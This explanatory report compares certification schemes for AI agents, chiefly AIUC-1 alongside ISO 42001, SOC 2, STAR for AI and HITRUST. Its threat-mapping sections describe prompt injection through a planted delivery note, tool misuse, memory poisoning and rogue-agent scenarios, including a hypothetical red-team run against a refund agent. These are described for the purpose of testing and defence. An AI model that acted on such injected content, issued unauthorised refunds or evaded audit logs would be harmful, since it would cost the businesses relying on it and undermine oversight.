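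The publicity can also include stronger claims than AIUC makes elsewhere. In Fieldguide's release, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani says that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy for enterprises, at scale". AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board, written two months later, is the better guide to what the certificate means. It states that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety.

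### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on October 19 that the two organisations had launched what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026), a guide for accountants, describes the review as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents.

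SOC 2 covers a company's general controls, so an accountant examining the refund agent's maker might check which employees can change the payment settings and whether someone approves each change. AIUC-1 adds tests for prompt injection and unauthorised actions by an agent, which SOC 2 does not cover.

Only licensed independent accountants may perform a SOC 2 examination (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), and only a firm accredited by AIUC may perform an AIUC-1 assessment. Schellman and Sensiba meet both conditions, so either could presumably handle a combined engagement, while an accounting firm without AIUC accreditation would need a partner for the AIUC-1 assessment. The SOC 2 requirements may change soon, because the AICPA is consulting on revisions to its criteria.

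The collaboration partly answers Zeltser's point about authority, because the AICPA, a professional body with a long record in assurance, now works with AIUC. But working with AIUC is different from supervising it, and more than two weeks after the announcement Sensiba still called AIUC "the accrediting body" and said it ran the technical evaluations. The AICPA also has an interest in the scheme's success, since its members could gain a new line of work.

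### The conflict-of-interest objection

AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests and issues the certificates. It also sells insurance for AI agents, and the certificate makes that insurance possible. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important question about the scheme, and cites Zack Korman's argument that it creates conflicts of interest at every step.

A standard that few companies can meet would bring in few customers, so its author has a reason to keep it manageable. A tester who helped repair an agent has a reason to find that the repairs worked. If a certifier refuses a certificate, it may lose the customer, and an insurer may lose a policy sale.

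Sigman emphasises that Schellman acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant, and argues that this makes its findings objective. By that reasoning, AIUC's findings are less objective, because by his account AIUC's team helps companies close the gaps identified in the gap assessment and then tests the result.

Some certified companies are also involved in the standard. UiPath is a "Founding Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, and KPMG joined the consortium of security leaders behind the standard when KPMG announced its own certificate. Standards bodies routinely draw on the industries they cover for expertise, so these ties would be unremarkable if a separate organisation did the testing and certifying.

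Zeltser's closest precedent is credit rating. Bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and he writes that this arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. An issuer unhappy with one agency could go to another, which pressured all of them to give generous ratings.

The comparison fits the auditors well, since a company can choose among them, but it fits AIUC less well. No rival can issue an AIUC-1 certificate, so a company that dislikes AIUC's tests would have to choose a different scheme or go without. Bond ratings are graded and public, so investors could eventually see that highly rated bonds had defaulted. Without published pass rates, AIUC's customers and other outsiders would find it much harder to notice that AIUC-1 certificates had become easier to earn.

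### Whether insurance disciplines AIUC

According to Zeltser, AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money.

Insurance has been central to AIUC from the start. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Goldman (2025) reported that the company launched in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round led by NFDG, investor Nat Friedman's firm. AIUC argued in *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* (2025) that businesses hesitate to deploy agents partly because they do not know who will be accountable when something goes wrong.

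The founders' argument has a respectable precedent. The newsletter Why You Should Join, in a piece promoting AIUC as an employer, compares AIUC's work to crash-test ratings, including those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. American car insurers fund the institute, and they want accurate tests because they pay for crashes. But the institute publishes its ratings, and its money comes from insurers rather than the carmakers whose cars it rates.

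The reply therefore depends on who pays when a certified agent causes a loss. Suppose the refund agent wrongly pays out $1 million and its maker is insured for the full amount. If AIUC carries the risk itself, it loses $1 million, which is probably far more than it earned from the certificate. If AIUC only arranges the policy for another insurer, that insurer would pay the claim, and AIUC might earn $6,000, a 15% commission on a $40,000 premium. AIUC could still lose income, since the insurer could end the arrangement or tie the commission to claims, but the pressure would be weaker and come later.

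The evidence does not show which of these is closer to the truth. AIUC's submission and the announcements by UiPath, Fieldguide and KPMG do not name the company that carries the insured risk, or state how much of AIUC's income comes from insurance rather than from certification and testing. A $15 million seed round is not much capital for an insurer facing million-dollar claims, which makes it more likely that another company carries most of the risk. However, AIUC may have raised more since or bought reinsurance.

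Even if AIUC bore every insured loss, the discipline would apply only to certified companies that also buy a policy, and only to harms that the policy covers. A shop's customers might suffer from leaked addresses, for example, without anyone filing a claim. An insurer that discovers a weak agent can also charge a higher premium, which protects the insurer but not the people who rely on the certificate.

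The founders have described an incentive that could work, but they have not yet published the facts that would show whether it does. AIUC can reasonably be judged by its own advice to the Financial Stability Board, which is that assessors should be transparent about their independence, conflicts of interest, testing methods, findings and limitations. In that submission, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in third-party assurance, but its statement of interest does not mention that it sells insurance. AIUC also warns there that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". AIUC-1 relies on one organisation for all its certification tests, so a blind spot in AIUC's methods could affect every certified agent at once.

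Zeltser still advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls. A conflict of interest is a reason to read the results before relying on the certificate, particularly for the safety and society requirements, where he thinks documentation alone is sometimes enough to pass.

### The vendor's choice of scope

A company decides which of its agents to submit for certification, and it may hold back the riskiest. This would be a problem even if AIUC only issued certificates, because even an independent auditor can examine only the agents the company submits.

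AIUC's scoping method determines which requirements apply to the agent under review, but does not appear to require a company to submit its other agents. Sigman's advice to begin with the riskiest agents partly addresses this, but he presents it as typical practice, not as a rule.

Some announcements describe their scope more clearly than others. KPMG names a single platform. UiPath describes a suite "including" three products, so a customer who uses a fourth would have to ask whether it is covered. Zeltser warns that when a report refers to "the agent" without specifying tools, model versions and data flows, the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer actually uses.

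Even a carefully worded certificate may not cover the agent in use, because buyers configure agents after they buy them. Suppose the maker gets its refund agent certified with a $100 cap and a limit of two refunds per customer per day. A shop installs it, connects its own payment service, raises the cap to $1,000 and adds a tool for changing delivery addresses. The certificate is still accurate about the product AIUC tested, but nobody has tested the shop's version.

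AIUC accepts this point and has proposed that the Financial Stability Board tell financial institutions that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled, and that they should validate their own use of the product. A company that certifies an agent it runs itself avoids much of this difficulty, because the system tested can be the one it uses. A shop that buys an agent needs to know which controls the maker has handled and which are its own responsibility. AIUC-1's control for documenting that division, E017.3, is optional.

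## How lists of known threats become controls and tests

AIUC-1 leaves each company to list the attacks its agent should withstand. B001 requires a taxonomy of adversarial risks, and C001 requires a broader list of risks, graded by severity and aligned with outside frameworks. To make these lists, the refund agent's maker can draw on threat catalogues, which are structured lists of known attacks or risks published by several organisations.

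### Three catalogues

The catalogue that deals most directly with agents is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 from OWASP, a non-profit known for its list of common web vulnerabilities. According to OWASP (2025), which released the list on December 10, 2025, it took more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the entries, which in brief are:

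- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: malicious content changes what the agent is trying to do.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
- ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse: the agent reuses, extends or leaks access that it inherited.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, prompt or other component from outside is compromised.
- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: the agent runs code that nobody intended it to run.
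- ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning: false information in what the agent stores or retrieves distorts its later decisions.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: an attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one error spreads through connected agents and systems.
- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: people trust the agent too much and approve something harmful.
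- ASI10, Rogue Agents: an agent departs from its intended purpose and acts harmfully.

OWASP wrote the entries in response to incidents. Its example for ASI01 is EchoLeak, a flaw that let hidden instructions in an email make Microsoft's Copilot leak company data. For ASI02 it cites Amazon Q, a coding assistant where an attacker inserted a prompt to delete files and cloud resources. The list is therefore firmly based on experience, but someone usually has to carry out or demonstrate an attack before it is included.

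Which ten risks to list is partly a matter of taste. AIVSS v0.8, OWASP's draft system for scoring agent risks, ranks its own ten by experts' assessments of their severity. It puts tool misuse first and goal manipulation last, whereas the Top 10 opens with goal hijack. The Top 10 also has no separate entry for "agent untraceability", which AIVSS lists and which an auditor who relies on logs would probably rank near the top.

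OWASP's older list for language-model applications is less useful here because its 2025 edition puts most of the risks from tools and permissions into a single entry, "excessive agency", and has no entry on messages between agents.

MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, organises its ATLAS catalogue around what attackers do. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and mitigations for attacks on AI-enabled systems. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into a system or taking data out of it, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as prompt injection. ATLAS case studies break down a real incident or a researcher's demonstration into the techniques used at each step.

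NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, compiled largely from research papers. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, and by whether they happen during training or after release. It covers much more than agents, including image classifiers.

Each catalogue treats the planted delivery note differently. In OWASP's list it is a goal hijack that leads to tool misuse. ATLAS would help a tester write out the steps, from getting the note into the order database to collecting the money. NIST would call it an indirect prompt injection, and a tester using its categories would consider how much the attacker knows about the agent. A company could reasonably use all three, since a risk heading, an attack sequence and a classification serve different purposes.

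### Tool misuse, from entry to finding

ASI02 lists ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as causes of tool misuse. This description is too general to test, so a tester has to turn it into a specific scenario.

AIVSS gives eleven attack scenarios for tool misuse. In one, an attacker hijacks an agent and uses its ordinary email tool for a spam campaign. In another, the attacker traps the agent in a loop that calls a resource-intensive tool until the system runs out of capacity. None of the eleven involves refunds, so someone testing the refund agent would have to adapt them. They could adapt the spam scenario by trying to make the agent issue refunds it shouldn't, and the loop scenario by trying to make it look up the same order thousands of times.

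The matching controls in AIUC-1 are mainly those under D003, such as approved tools, parameter checks and limits on refunds. D004.1 calls for an outside tester to try to get past them.

Suppose the testers write three versions of the delivery note, each claiming that staff have approved refunds on six $80 orders. The first contains only that claim, the second adds a fake ticket number, and the third adds both the ticket number and supporting notes planted on earlier orders. The testers try each version 50 times. The agent requests refunds in none of the attempts with the first version, 6 with the second and 20 with the third. The payment service enforces its limit of two refunds per customer per day every time.

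The testers could report this as a 17% failure rate across all 150 attempts, a 40% failure rate for the strongest attack, or no breaches of the refund limit. The last figure is fair to report, because the limit exists to contain an agent that has been fooled. But an attacker can still collect $160 a day from each account.

An acceptance criterion specifies in advance which of these figures decides whether the agent passes. The agent would pass if the criterion were "no attempt may pay out more than $160" but fail if it were "no version may produce refund requests in more than 5% of attempts". The company has a reason to prefer the first, so a buyer should find out who chose the criterion and whether they chose it before seeing the results.

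The testers then have to decide how serious the result is. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, show in unusual detail how an auditor might do this. They note that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies exist and argue that almost all of them stop at naming risks. Their example, the leakage of personal data, uses published test results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023.

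The tests put an email address in the model's input and measured how often the model revealed it. The rate was 0% when the input contained no example of the model disclosing such data, 51% with one example and 84% with three. On a severity scale from 0 to 5, these results score 1, 4 and 5. The worst result determines the overall grade, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three rates gives about 45%, which would hide the most useful finding, that a single example is enough to make the model reveal the address about half the time.

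The thresholds are a judgement too. For data revealed from the input, the top severity begins at a 60% disclosure rate, but for data the model memorised in training it begins at 30%. The authors' reason is that people who put data into a conversation have some awareness of the exposure, while people whose data was in the training set have none. A 51% rate therefore counts as severity 4 for input data and severity 5 for memorised data. The authors call the thresholds a first-pass calibration.

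Eticas, the auditing company behind the taxonomy, discloses the thresholds only for its worked example, so nobody outside the company could use its method to grade the refund agent's 40%. The July text of AIUC-1 contains no attack scenarios for D004.1 and no rule for grading the results. An outsider can follow the public documents from ASI02 to D003 and D004, but needs the company's audit report to go further.

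The trace also exposes a gap in the logging controls. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that ASI02 calls for logs of the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. For a refund, these are the amount and the account that receives the money. Tracking every tool call is a core measure in D003, but only the optional E015.2 explicitly covers the parameters. A company could log six calls to the refund tool without recording where the money went, and an auditor might accept that. Zhao also proposes comparing the agent's log with an independent record that every relevant action must reach, checking each for entries missing from the other. For refunds, this record could be the payment service's own log.

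### Ten threats against AIUC-1

The table below matches the threats on the OWASP agentic list to the requirements and measures in the July 2026 text of AIUC-1 by comparing their wording. "Mandatory" covers the measures that AIUC lists as "shoulds", for companies to which the requirement applies. "Optional" covers the "mays" and the "shoulds" under C009, because a company can leave out that whole requirement. The last column lists safeguards relevant to each threat that are missing from the matched requirements and measures.

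| OWASP entry | Mandatory | Optional | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Attack testing (B001), detection (B002), input filtering (B005) | Scanning the agent's configuration for injections (B006) | None apparent |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Authorisation, limits and call records (D003), outside tests (D004) | Human approval (D003), policy check before each call (B006), logged parameters (E015) | None apparent |
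| ASI03 Identity and privilege | Data access limits (A003), credential storage (A008), caller authentication (B008) | Unique agent identity, permissions for one subtask (A003) | None apparent |
| ASI04 Supply chain | Due diligence on model providers (E006), approved services only (B006), package safeguards in generated code (B010) | Monitoring of tool definitions (B006), model integrity checks (B008) | Due diligence on tool suppliers |
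| ASI05 Code execution | Restrictions on the agent's reach (B006), output checks (C006), secure code patterns (B010) | Sandbox (B006) | None apparent |
| ASI06 Memory poisoning | General input filtering (B005) and attack testing (B001) | None specific to memory | Checks on what the agent stores and later reuses |
| ASI07 Communication between agents | Authentication and encryption (B008) | Message signing (B008) | Checks on whether a genuine message is a proper one |
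| ASI08 Cascading failures | Limits on tool use (D003), failure plans (E001–E003) | Review of tool-use patterns (D003), user intervention (a "should" within C009, which is optional as a whole) | Tests of how errors spread between agents |
| ASI09 Trust exploitation | Filtering of deceptive outputs (C003), disclosure that the user is dealing with AI (E016) | Expressions of uncertainty (D001), human approval (D003) | Help for approvers in judging a misleading request |
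| ASI10 Rogue agents | Restrictions and alerts (B006), call records (D003) | User intervention (a "should" within C009, which is optional as a whole), tamper-evident logs (E015) | Tests of whether staff can stop the agent |

Another reader could classify several of these differently. For example, input filtering might count as protection against memory poisoning, since poisoned memories can originate in the agent's inputs. "None apparent" means only that AIUC-1 addresses the main kinds of safeguard, which may still be inadequate.

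Memory poisoning has the weakest match. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on customers between conversations, and a customer says that staff have exempted him from sending photographs of broken goods. The agent saves this as a fact. A month later, in a new conversation, it reads the note and refunds a kettle without asking for a photograph.

An input filter might miss the original remark because it contains no instruction. By the time the remark does harm, it is part of the agent's own notes, which the company may not filter. Ordinary testing could also miss the problem, because a tester who starts a fresh session for every attempt never sees what one session leaves for the next.

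None of the measures in AIUC-1's groups A to D mentions an agent's stored memory, although the attack testing that B001 requires could include it. But AIUC tells the Financial Stability Board that systems should prevent or detect manipulation through memory, and that a change to an agent's memory can be grounds for reassessment. The refund cap would still apply if an agent's memory were poisoned, so AIUC-1 limits the damage from poisoning better than it prevents it.

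Cascading failures are harder to match to AIUC-1 because the standard mostly covers one system at a time. According to SC Media, OWASP describes these failures as an initial defect that amplifies until it affects the whole system. Symptoms include rapid spread, spread between customers' environments, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions.

Suppose one of the shop's agents misreads a complaint and marks a whole batch of kettles as dangerous. The refund agent sees the warning and refunds 500 customers $40 each, $20,000 in total. It stays within its $100 cap and its limit of two refunds per customer per day, and every refund is correct given the warning. A cap on the shop's total refunds per hour would limit the loss. D003's requirement for "rate limits and transaction caps" allows such a cap, but a company can choose limits that apply only to single customers.

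If the shop certifies only the refund agent, the audit may also not cover the agent that made the mistake. The failure plans under E001 to E003 would help staff respond, but only after the harm has started. In its submission, AIUC advises financial institutions to test interactions between agents and recovery from failures, but the standard has no requirement dedicated to either.

The match is much better for communication between agents, because B008's core measures on authentication and encryption also cover those connections. These measures would address an AIVSS scenario in which a rogue server impersonates a trusted agent to extract data.

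However, authentication only shows who sent a message. If an attacker has already fooled the shop's complaints agent, its request for 500 refunds will arrive encrypted and from the right sender. B008 also suggests checking messages against a fixed format, but it describes this for MCP tool calls rather than for messages between agents. A harmful request can also fit the format.

*AIUC-1: Crosswalks OWASP Top 10 For Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2026), published on May 25, maps each document to the other. It identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. OWASP's summary lists five of them: agent identity, runtime containment, architectural monitoring, supply chain attestation and schema controls (checks on the format of data).

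These fit the table fairly well. Unique identities, sandboxes, monitoring of tool definitions and format checks appear in the July text, but only as optional measures. AIUC could close much of this gap by making existing measures mandatory. The main difference is that the summary doesn't name memory poisoning as a gap. It lists it among the threats that the crosswalk aligns with AIUC-1's controls. Memory poisoning may be one of the three areas that the summary leaves out, or OWASP may give more credit to general controls such as input filtering.

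### What a crosswalk proves

A match in a crosswalk shows only that someone has compared two texts and judged that they address the same topic. Companies can easily overinterpret these matches, especially now that there are so many. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks.

Some crosswalks record the kind of match between controls. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) compares NIST's framework for managing AI risk with a general catalogue of controls. It labels each pair with a relationship, such as "subset of" or "intersects with", and a number for the relationship's strength. This is much more informative than a tick, because two controls that intersect may have only a small part in common.

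Crosswalks can also mislead when people chain them together. ASI02 overlaps with D003, partly because both concern limits on tools. D003 also includes a record of tool calls, so it overlaps with any framework that requires activity logs. But keeping activity logs does not limit an agent's tools, even though the two crosswalks seem to connect them.

Even an exact match is no evidence that a control works. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list AIUC-1's requirement on personal data leaks, A006, as an exact match for the risk in their example. They write that a single mapping "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level", where the regimes are the seven outside frameworks they match to this risk. The qualifier "at the conceptual level" is important because the model in the example got the lowest possible grade. A company using that model could add a filter to meet A006,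 and the match would still be exact if the filter missed half the leaks.

A crosswalk also cannot reveal an attack that is missing from both documents. If the refund agent has a weakness that nobody has catalogued, the table has no row for it and still looks complete. Adding more catalogues only partly helps, because they draw on many of the same incidents and probably many of the same experts.

Crosswalks are more useful for finding what is missing. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* compares the industry group's AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a separate catalogue of controls, with AIUC-1 to identify gaps and overlaps. Its stated purpose is to help companies with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the matrix's requirements as well.

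Suppose a matrix of this kind requires a unique identity for every agent. The reviewer would find the same measure under A003, note that it is optional there, and record a partial gap. The certificate alone would not prove that the company meets the requirement, so the company would need to show that it chose the optional measure or add it. A gap is often better evidence than a match, because a reader can confirm from the text that a requirement is missing, but a match doesn't show whether the company has done anything effective.

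### How catalogues age

AIUC's quarterly revisions do not keep every part of the standard current. B001 lists the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2 as a suggested source of attack classifications. NIST published a new edition in March 2025, but the January, April and July 2026 releases of the standard all kept the old reference.

The practical harm is probably small. AIUC mentions the NIST taxonomy only as an example, so a company can use the 2025 edition, and the 2023 edition already covers indirect prompt injection. But the 2025 edition has a section on agent security, which someone testing an agent would want. An auditor could accept a taxonomy based on either edition.

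Quarterly revision has worked better elsewhere. AIUC added requirements on secrets and generated code within months of each other. OWASP published its agentic list, dated 2026, before either addition. Between editions, OWASP publishes quarterly round-ups of new exploits and files each case under existing entries in its lists. The round-up for April to June 2026 covers six cases involving AI integrations, coding tools and browser agents.

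Filing new attacks under existing categories keeps the vocabulary stable, so a company can compare its test results from one quarter to the next. The drawback is that a new kind of attack may go unnoticed. If someone found a way to exploit how two refund agents negotiate with each other, OWASP could file it under insecure communication (ASI07), and a company that had already checked off ASI07 might see no reason to test again.

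The certified company is therefore partly responsible for staying current. C001 lists maintaining the risk taxonomy as a core measure, which includes updating it after incidents, and B002 calls for a quarterly review of the rules for detecting attacks. The quarterly tests can also include attacks that no catalogue lists yet, if the testers look for them. But attackers can adapt to a defence well before the next scheduled review or test.

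A crosswalk goes out of date when either of the two documents it maps changes. The Cloud Security Alliance took comments on its mapping until December 28, 2025, before AIUC added its requirements on secrets and generated code. OWASP published its crosswalk in May 2026, seven weeks before the July release. A company that relies on either crosswalk would have to check later changes itself.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues deal with this by tying each audit to a version of their taxonomy. Their worked example uses version 2.0.0, where the risk is called "PII leakage". Version 3.0.0 broadens it to leaks of any sensitive information, and the old identifier redirects to the new one. Without the version number, a reader might assume the test had covered passwords and trade secrets, when it had covered only email addresses. The refund agent's report should likewise state which edition of each catalogue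 its testers used.

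## Other certification schemes and official standards for agents

The refund agent's maker could show a buyer several certificates besides AIUC-1. They differ in what they cover (a company, a product or a single deployment), what evidence the auditor collects and how often, and who vouches for the certifier. Some have stronger supervision than AIUC-1 but contain much less about agents.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

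ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular agent, so a bank with a credit-scoring model and a company that sells refund agents can both earn one.

ISO 42001's breadth leaves it short on detail. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, compares how four standards treat false statements by a model. ISO 42001 does not mention such statements. Its nearest control directs an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, but gives no further guidance. If the refund agent invented a generous returns policy, an ISO auditor would look for a written testing procedure and records that staff followed it, but would not have to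 find out how often the agent invents policies.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues match their own list of risks to ISO 42001, but they do not treat its control on impact assessments as equivalent to a risk, because the control describes an activity, not a harm. A company can carry out an excellent impact assessment and still sell an agent that leaks addresses.

ISO 42001 has stronger controls on who does the certifying. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States, accredit the certifiers, which must meet the requirements in ISO/IEC 42006, including impartiality. Under the general ISO rules that 42006 supplements, a certifier may not advise a client on building the management system it later certifies. AIUC's team, by contrast, helps companies close gaps and then tests the result.

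Impartiality is only part of independence, however. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. ISO 42006 deals with control of the auditor. On that scale, an outside firm paid by the client would get a 2. If the firm relies on logs that the client could edit, the evidence gets a 1, so the whole audit gets at most a 1.

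Shared components matter once certifiers use AI to read a client's records. A reviewer built on the same model as the refund agent may well accept the same planted delivery note as genuine. Adding more such reviewers helps little. If the misses of *n* reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

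ISO 42001 has a control on keeping event logs while an AI system is in use, so an auditor can ask to see evidence from live operation. But most of the evidence shows whether staff follow their routines. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) is far more detailed. Version 1.1 has 247 controls in 18 domains, according to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, a comparison by the audit firm Linford & Co. Companies report on these controls through a questionnaire, and the Alliance lists the companies in its STAR Registry, a public record of cloud and AI providers.

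The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out the two levels of STAR for AI, the programme built on the matrix. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers. It can also submit them to Valid-AI-ted, an automated check that scores them and adds a badge to the listing. In ISO's vocabulary this is a declaration, because no outsider has examined the service. If the refund agent's maker writes that its payment service caps refunds at $100, the software can score the answer but presumably can't check whether the cap exists.

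Level 2 involves an outside auditor. When the Alliance launched it on November 20, 2025, a company needed an ISO 42001 certificate, the completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The Alliance has since accepted more routes, and its *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists four, each with the questionnaire: ISO 27001 (the general standard for information security), ISO 42001, both together, or SOC 2. Two companies at Level 2 may therefore have gone through quite different audits, and one may have no certified AI management system, so a buyer should ask which route a company took.

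On the ISO routes, the auditor must submit the certification to the registry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's guide *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (October 2026). That should make it harder for a company to list a certificate it doesn't hold.

The matrix does call for evidence from live operation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers companies that build applications on top of models, such as the maker of the refund agent. Auditors check that the company has defined, documented and approved each agent's role, permitted actions and accessible interfaces. They also look for counts of attempted plugin misuse, red-teaming reports, and logs tagged with the deployed version. The version tags would let an auditor compare the agent's refunds before and after a model change.

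The guidelines call for an independent assessment at least once a year and a new or updated one after significant changes. Auditors are expected to adapt the procedures using professional judgement, so one auditor may read a month of refund logs while another accepts a screenshot of the logging settings.

STAR for AI has no level specifically for agents as of November 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's CSAI Foundation includes agent certification in its mission, and the Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) describes two projects that might contribute to it, though neither is a certificate yet. One is an annex to the matrix, with a rollout from June 2026 to December 2027. The annex covers catastrophic risks, such as loss of human oversight, and concentrates on what companies can test in production. The other is Autonomous Action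 Runtime Management (AARM), an open specification for securing an agent's actions as it takes them.

### AIUC-1 in the STAR Registry

For now, the registry relies on AIUC-1 for information about agents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced on June 30 that companies with both a STAR listing and an AIUC-1 certificate can add an "AI Agent Trustmark" to the listing. Buyers can then find the AIUC-1 certificate alongside a company's other security documents.

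The Alliance does not claim to have repeated any of AIUC's work. Its announcement describes the trustmark as a sign of "independent validation of the AI agent via quarterly red-teaming", but AIUC runs the technical tests, so the validation depends on AIUC's independence. The announcement also lists the Alliance as a technical contributor to AIUC-1, so its endorsement is not an outsider's, though it has some value because the Alliance has a reputation to protect.

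The trustmark is also easy to misread. A STAR listing may be based only on a self-assessment, and the announcement does not restrict the trustmark to Level 2. A company's listing could therefore include both an audited agent and unaudited answers about everything else. Because the trustmark belongs to the company's listing, a shop would still have to check that the certificate behind it covered the refund agent.

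### HITRUST

HITRUST, best known for security certification in American health care, adds AI requirements to an assessment when it covers the security of AI systems. Under a draft requirement on model changes, for example, the company must document, test and approve every change of model before deployment. When it upgrades to a newer version of someone else's model, it must also obtain and review the release notes.

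This is more specific than AIUC-1, which covers approval of model changes but doesn't mention release notes. But neither helps much when a provider updates a model without telling its customers.

HITRUST scores each requirement at five levels. The assessor examines whether the company has a policy, has a procedure for following it, has implemented it, measures how well it works, and manages the problems it finds. To score implementation, the assessor uses evidence from operation, checking a sample of past changes for test results and approvals. At the measurement level, the company might track the percentage of its models that changed without documentation.

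Sampling can easily miss occasional lapses. If the maker changed its models 20 times in a year and skipped the tests twice, an assessor who picked five changes at random would miss both lapses about 55% of the time. The sample also covers only model changes, so it can show that the maker tested a new model before release, but not how the agent handled refunds afterwards.

### What SOC 2 leaves out

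SOC 2 has five categories of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, and no category has criteria specific to prompt injection or false statements by a model. A company can choose to add controls for these risks to the list its accountant examines. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors who receive a SOC 2 report to check whether it covers AI-specific risks.

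Processing integrity is the category most relevant to the refund agent's main risk, because it covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. If the maker includes it, the accountant could test whether refunds stayed within the limits.

A SOC 2 Type 2 examination draws on live operation, so it provides a long record of whether controls worked. However, SOC 2 has no fixed list of controls for agents, whereas AIUC-1 has such a list but lacks the long record. The AICPA's combined offering with AIUC and the SOC 2 route in STAR for AI are both attempts to add the missing list to SOC 2.

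### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it covers | Evidence | How often | Who stands behind the certifier | Evidence from live operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Agents or products that the vendor selects | Code, configuration, logs, technical tests | Yearly audit, tests at least every three months | Nobody above AIUC, which accredits the auditors | Yes, but the most detailed logs are optional |
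| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Policies, records, interviews | Three-year certificate, surveillance at least yearly | National accreditation bodies, under ISO/IEC 42006 | Some, mainly about staff routines |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | An AI service | The company's own answers | No outside audit | No certifier | No independent check |
| STAR for AI Level 2 | An AI service and the organisation behind it | ISO certificate or SOC 2 report, plus the questionnaire | Independent assessment at least yearly under the matrix | ISO accreditation or the accounting profession, depending on the route | Yes, including logs and misuse counts |
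| HITRUST (draft on model changes) | An organisation's control of its deployed models | Policies, procedures, samples, measurements | Changes over the past 12 months | HITRUST | Yes, about changes of model |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A service company's controls | Tests of those controls | Usually yearly, covering 6 to 12 months | The accounting profession | Yes, for the controls the company lists |

The other certificates share AIUC-1's limitation that they do not cover a buyer's deployment unless the buyer is also the company that obtained them.

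Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1, ISO 42001, STAR for AI and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US guide. In their view, AI changes so quickly that a standard with specific technical measures needs constant revision, while one that refers to "best practices" lasts longer but gives auditors little to check. ISO 42001 is at the abstract end of the range and is revised perhaps every five years. AIUC-1 is at the specific end and is revised quarterly, which they acknowledge makes it rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

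Their example of false statements shows the difference. AIUC-1 has a dedicated requirement that lists safeguards, such as showing users the sources of an answer. NIST's companion guide on generative AI identifies the risk and recommends voluntary measures against it. The AI Controls Matrix has only a general control on checking outputs, and ISO 42001 has only its control on verification and validation.

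The comparison has a serious conflict of interest, which the report declares. It states that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, but its list of affiliations shows four. The AIUC authors say they applied the same dimensions to all four standards and used only published texts. Their co-authors checked the comparison for accuracy and fairness but took no position on the merits of AIUC-1.

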